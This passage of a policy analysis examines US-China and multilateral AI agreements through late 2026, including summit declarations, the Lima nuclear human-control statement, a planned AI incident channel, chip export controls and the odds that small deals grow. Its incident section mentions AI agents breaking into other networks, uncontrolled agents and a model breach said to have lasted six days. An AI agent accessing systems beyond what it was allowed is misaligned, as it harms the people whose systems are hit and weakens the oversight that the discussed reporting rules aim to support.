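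## What have governments agreed on AI so far?

No international agreement in force by late November 2026 limited training compute or sent inspectors into a data centre. Governments had signed declarations, held talks and announced one hotline. These steps demanded far less than the draft superintelligence treaty would, but they are still a useful test of the argument from shared interests. Each required so little of governments that a refusal is hard to blame on the difficulty of verification.

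### Who signed what

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union declared at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The United States and China both signed, which is the closest they have come to accepting premise 1 in a joint text. The signatories agreed that many of the risks are international and that countries should cooperate on them, but none made a promise that another government could check. More summits followed, along with an international scientific report on AI safety. Since 2023, a separate series of meetings has dealt with military AI.

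| Meeting | Main content of the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 (military) | Use military AI responsibly | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Cooperate on the risks of frontier AI | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks | Signed | Did not sign |
| Seoul, September 2024 (military) | Keep people appropriately involved in military AI | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
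| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive, ethical and safe | Declined | Signed |
| A Coruña, February 2026 (military) | Practical steps towards responsible use | Declined | Declined |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cooperate voluntarily, mostly on spreading AI's benefits | Signed | Signed |

All seven texts are voluntary, and the two powers both backed only three of them. The United States declined to sign the Paris statement, although its wording on catastrophic risk was milder than that of the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States had signed 15 months earlier. The main change since then was a new president. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that too much regulation could kill a new industry. Britain also declined to sign, but partly because it thought the text contained too little on national security.

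At A Coruña, only 35 of 85 countries signed a voluntary text. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments there faced a prisoner's dilemma, since each wanted responsible rules but feared restricting itself while its adversaries moved fast. The low number of signatories is a bad sign for stricter agreements, because a voluntary text restricts governments very little.

The United Nations has tried to build a common understanding of the evidence on AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a panel of 40 scientists to summarise AI research every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, and neither body can carry out inspections. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

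The panel could still help with premise 5. A Chinese official who discounts warnings from American companies might believe the same warnings from a group that includes Chinese scientists, much as governments came to trust the scientific panels on ozone. But the panel will find it harder to persuade an American administration that voted against it.

A few states have gone further and accepted legal obligations. In 2024, the United States, Britain and the EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty exempts national security and China has not signed it, so it does little about the dangers that might lead rivals to cooperate.

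### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on May 14, 2024, out of an interest in avoiding accidents and misunderstandings. They issued no joint statement. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The group did not meet again before Biden left office.

That November, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments' published accounts include this statement, so there is no dispute about what they agreed. The agreement reflects a minimal shared interest, since no government wants a software error to start a nuclear war.

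The promise also didn't require either government to change much. Keeping people in charge of nuclear launches was already American policy, and there was little sign that China planned anything else. Neither government can check the other's compliance, because nobody outside a command system can see whether an officer weighed the evidence or just approved what a computer recommended. A state could also automate part of the process during a crisis by changing its software. The Lima statement is therefore good evidence that rivals can agree on a rule they both want to follow anyway, but it doesn't show that either would give up something it wanted.

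### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026 and set up two bodies to manage trade and investment. In interviews around the summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were also discussing guardrails for the most powerful AI models. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that Bessent did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead in AI. He said the United States would put in its own best practices and values and then "roll those out to the world".

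He may have meant that China would have no reason to talk if it were winning, or that the United States would refuse to negotiate if it were behind. Either way, he was describing talks in which the leading country sets the terms, and it would be hard to persuade China to accept that.

Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI in New York on September 20, at the end of a round of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions the discussion in one sentence. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), the Chinese commerce ministry places it "under" the two countries' trade consultation mechanism and counts it as their first official dialogue on AI, although they had earlier held AI talks in Geneva.

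Putting AI under the trade talks has the advantage that those talks have kept meeting. The New York meeting was their eighth round, whereas the Geneva group met once. But this goes against Thorbecke's advice to keep safety separate from tariffs, and if the trade truce collapses, the AI dialogue could end too. It also leaves finance officials in charge of a subject that will need engineers.

Before Xi's state visit to Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). At the White House on September 24, Xi said the two countries should prevent the misuse of AI and draw on each other's strengths in it instead of guarding against each other, as Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’* reports.

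The White House published the results late on September 25 in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published a Chinese list the next day, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). AI is seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

The White House and Chinese accounts describe the substance of the agreement in almost the same words. The White House announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (quoted in The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), and the Chinese sentence is the same except that it says "AI" instead of "SI". Both texts also announce a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and another exchange by the end of November. Diplomats had presumably negotiated the wording. But the White House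 added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which does not appear in the Chinese list.

Both governments also said that they wanted a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but they meant different things by fairness. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told reporters that it means "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). On the same day, Trump told reporters in Washington that the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would "keep it that way", CBS News reported.

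### From an accident to an alert

The incident channel serves a common interest. If a Chinese company's AI agents accidentally broke into an American port's computers, Washington might take it for an attack by the Chinese state. A prompt warning could prevent retaliation and help the port's engineers stop the agents. Before the summit, Bessent named two dangers that the channel might cover, uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab48, an Arabic-language news site.

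A government that receives such a warning can't be sure it is honest, because a state that had attacked on purpose might also call it an accident. But if the warning includes the addresses the agents are using, engineers can check that part by blocking them and seeing whether the intrusion stops. A government that helps end an attack is more believable than one that only denies responsibility. Nobody can check for incidents that the other side doesn't report, though in a first step this matters less than cheating on a compute limit would.

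The September announcements left out most of the details needed to run the channel. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. More than seven weeks later, EconoTimes (2026) reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

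Much of the work has to happen inside each country. As the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo told VOA, companies must report incidents to their own governments before those governments can apply an agreed threshold for warning each other. In the example of the port, an alert depends on a chain of events:

1. The Chinese company notices what its agents are doing.
2. The company tells its government.
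3. Officials decide that the incident is above the agreed threshold.
4. They send the warning to somebody in Washington who can act on it.

If each link has an 80 percent chance of holding, the warning arrives 41 percent of the time, rising to 81 percent if each link has a 95 percent chance. The channel is only the last link, so a perfect telephone line would do little good if companies missed or hid incidents. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the Hugging Face breach, a failure at the start of the chain.

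Existing reporting rules have gaps. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts by itself only if it kills or injures somebody. The attack on Hugging Face lasted six days and injured nobody, so a developer in the same position might report such an attack late or not at all. Somebody would also have to forward any report from the state office to the federal government.

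Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The rules seem to be written for operators whose own networks have been hit, so a developer whose agents have hit someone else's network may not think they apply.

Agreeing on the threshold is difficult too. The Hugging Face breach would qualify if unauthorised access were enough, as Triolo expects, but it might not if the two governments focused on serious harm, as Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects. A low threshold would produce many trivial alerts as agents became more common, and staff who receive several a day may stop reading them carefully.

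Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Such an incident would be reason enough to have the channel, but governments would also be most secretive about incidents of this kind. Triolo thought the channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information. Sharing such information involves the transparency-security trade-off, since a warning about a flaw in widely used software, for example, could help the receiving government's hackers as well as its engineers.

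### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent described the next steps for the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) adds that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Bessent's expectation that the two sides would exchange testing methods does not mean that China had agreed to do so.

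Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Segye Ilbo's *APEC 계기 만난 트럼프·시진핑...대만·무역·AI 테이블에*, a Korean report based on Chinese state media, says Trump also expressed willingness to cooperate on AI. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall US-China relationship but published no timetable.

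Bessent was more specific the next day. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia.

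The published Chinese account does not contradict him, but it differs in two ways. Xi's call for human control is his own appeal, not a joint commitment, and it concerns AI in general, without mentioning armed forces. The White House had not yet released its own account when the news aggregator HeadTopics summarised the coverage in *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

Bessent was probably describing a real conversation. Xi had been raising human control for months, and China had already agreed in 2024 to human control over the use of nuclear weapons. But Bessent may have presented a general appeal that Trump liked as a military commitment, or the two leaders may have understood the exchange differently. If the Chinese armed forces later deployed autonomous weapons, Americans could accuse China of breaking a promise, and Beijing could truthfully reply that it had not published one.

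His wording is also vague. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then selects every target without further instructions. This would satisfy the rule about major operations, because a person was involved in launching the attack, but it might break the broader rule about "any military decisions". The Lima statement was much clearer, since it named one kind of weapon and one decision. Under either wording, neither government could easily verify what the other's commanders and computers were doing.

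The next round of the AI dialogue was planned for after the summit. On November 21 the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both sides had confirmed it for November 27 and that officials were preparing it within the trade mechanism. Trump and Xi also expect to meet in December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. In September they promised to support each other as hosts of the two summits, but Xinhua's list of outcomes includes no plan for AI beyond the November exchange.

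### The chip controls of November 16

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics reports that the rules require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, exempt companies headquartered in the US, and took effect on the day the presidents met. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese account of the talks mentioned the chips.

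Bessent saw no conflict between the controls and the agreement on military AI. In the same CNBC interview, he said that requiring a human in military decisions had "nothing to do with competition". He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump told Fox News that China might be allowed to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced.

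This is consistent with compatible interests, since two states can cooperate to prevent accidental war while competing for better chips, just as the superpowers ran a hotline while building missiles. But it is evidence against premise 2 as applied to the United States, which in the same week accepted restraint where it had to give up almost nothing and tightened controls to protect its lead. American policy seems to aim at winning the race safely rather than avoiding it.

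The controls could also help with verification, because licensing gives Washington a better idea of where American chips are, and an agreement could build on those records. But Bessent noted that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200s it was still allowed to buy, because it wanted to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it succeeds, inspectors will have to count chips from Chinese factories, and threatening to withhold imports will no longer persuade Beijing to let them in.

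Beijing can also apply pressure by restricting exports. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November. The wider trade truce runs until January 10, 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An incident channel that started work that winter could therefore be tested by several disputes almost at once.

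### Do small agreements lead to larger ones?

The United States and China have made a start on the lowest level of possible agreements. They have agreed to an incident channel, but have not shown that it works. They may soon exchange testing methods, as American and British institutes already do. Those institutes jointly tested several models in 2024. The Lima statement belongs one level higher, with bans on particular uses, and the Shenzhen understanding would too if both governments confirmed it in writing. Governments have not agreed to any compute limits or moratoriums.

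The two governments agreed to ban one use of AI before they had a working incident channel, so states don't have to reach agreements in a fixed order. The two governments have taken the steps that required the smallest concessions, and neither gave up a capability it was known to want in any of them.

Sisson told VOA that even a small agreement in November could be a foundation for later cooperation. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, made a similar point about farm trade, telling The Straits Times that easy results "can also build more mutual trust". Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, was more doubtful and thought the limited results of September might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

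Easy steps build trust slowly because an insincere government would take them too. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 50 percent chance that Beijing is serious about restraint. It thinks a serious Chinese government would be 95 percent likely to join an incident channel, and a stalling one 80 percent likely. If Beijing joins, Washington's estimate should rise only to 54 percent. Suppose instead that Beijing lets American inspectors into one large data centre, which a serious government would be 60 percent likely to do and an insincere one 10 percent. Washington's estimate should then rise from 50 to 86 percent. The same reasoning applies to Beijing's view of Washington.

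Some limited agreements have grown into stronger ones, and others have stagnated. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer didn't limit CFCs and only committed governments to share research and keep talking, yet the Montreal Protocol, which did limit them, followed about two and a half years later. The convention gave governments a place to negotiate just as the evidence was getting stronger. The Moscow-Washington hotline also came shortly before a treaty, the partial nuclear test ban of August 1963, but both followed the Cuban missile crisis, and fear probably did more than the hotline to produce the treaty.

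The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. Their militaries have had a maritime safety mechanism since 1998. It did not prevent a collision between an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter in 2001, and China cancelled the mechanism's meetings in 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The mechanism has survived, and officers met in Shanghai during the week of the Shenzhen summit to review safety at sea and in the air, as Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports. But in 28 years it has not led to any limit on forces.

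The closest precedent is from 2015, when Xi and Barack Obama promised that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. They also set up a hotline and regular ministerial talks on cybercrime. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions for a while, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise. The talks did not lead to anything larger, perhaps because China still wanted the technology and neither side had a good way to prove who was behind an attack.

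Small agreements therefore seem to help when the shared interest is growing anyway, or when they build something the larger agreement will need. The AI channel could do the second, because companies would have to get used to reporting incidents, and each government would need technical staff who understood frontier models and knew their counterparts. Those reporting habits and staff would help with verification later. However, the channel would not give anyone experience of opening a data centre to a rival, and leaders could use it as proof that they had dealt with the danger.

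Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. A published list of incidents each government must report, with named offices to send and receive warnings, would be a better sign of progress. The most informative event would be one government alerting the other to an embarrassing failure at one of its own companies before the other side had noticed it.
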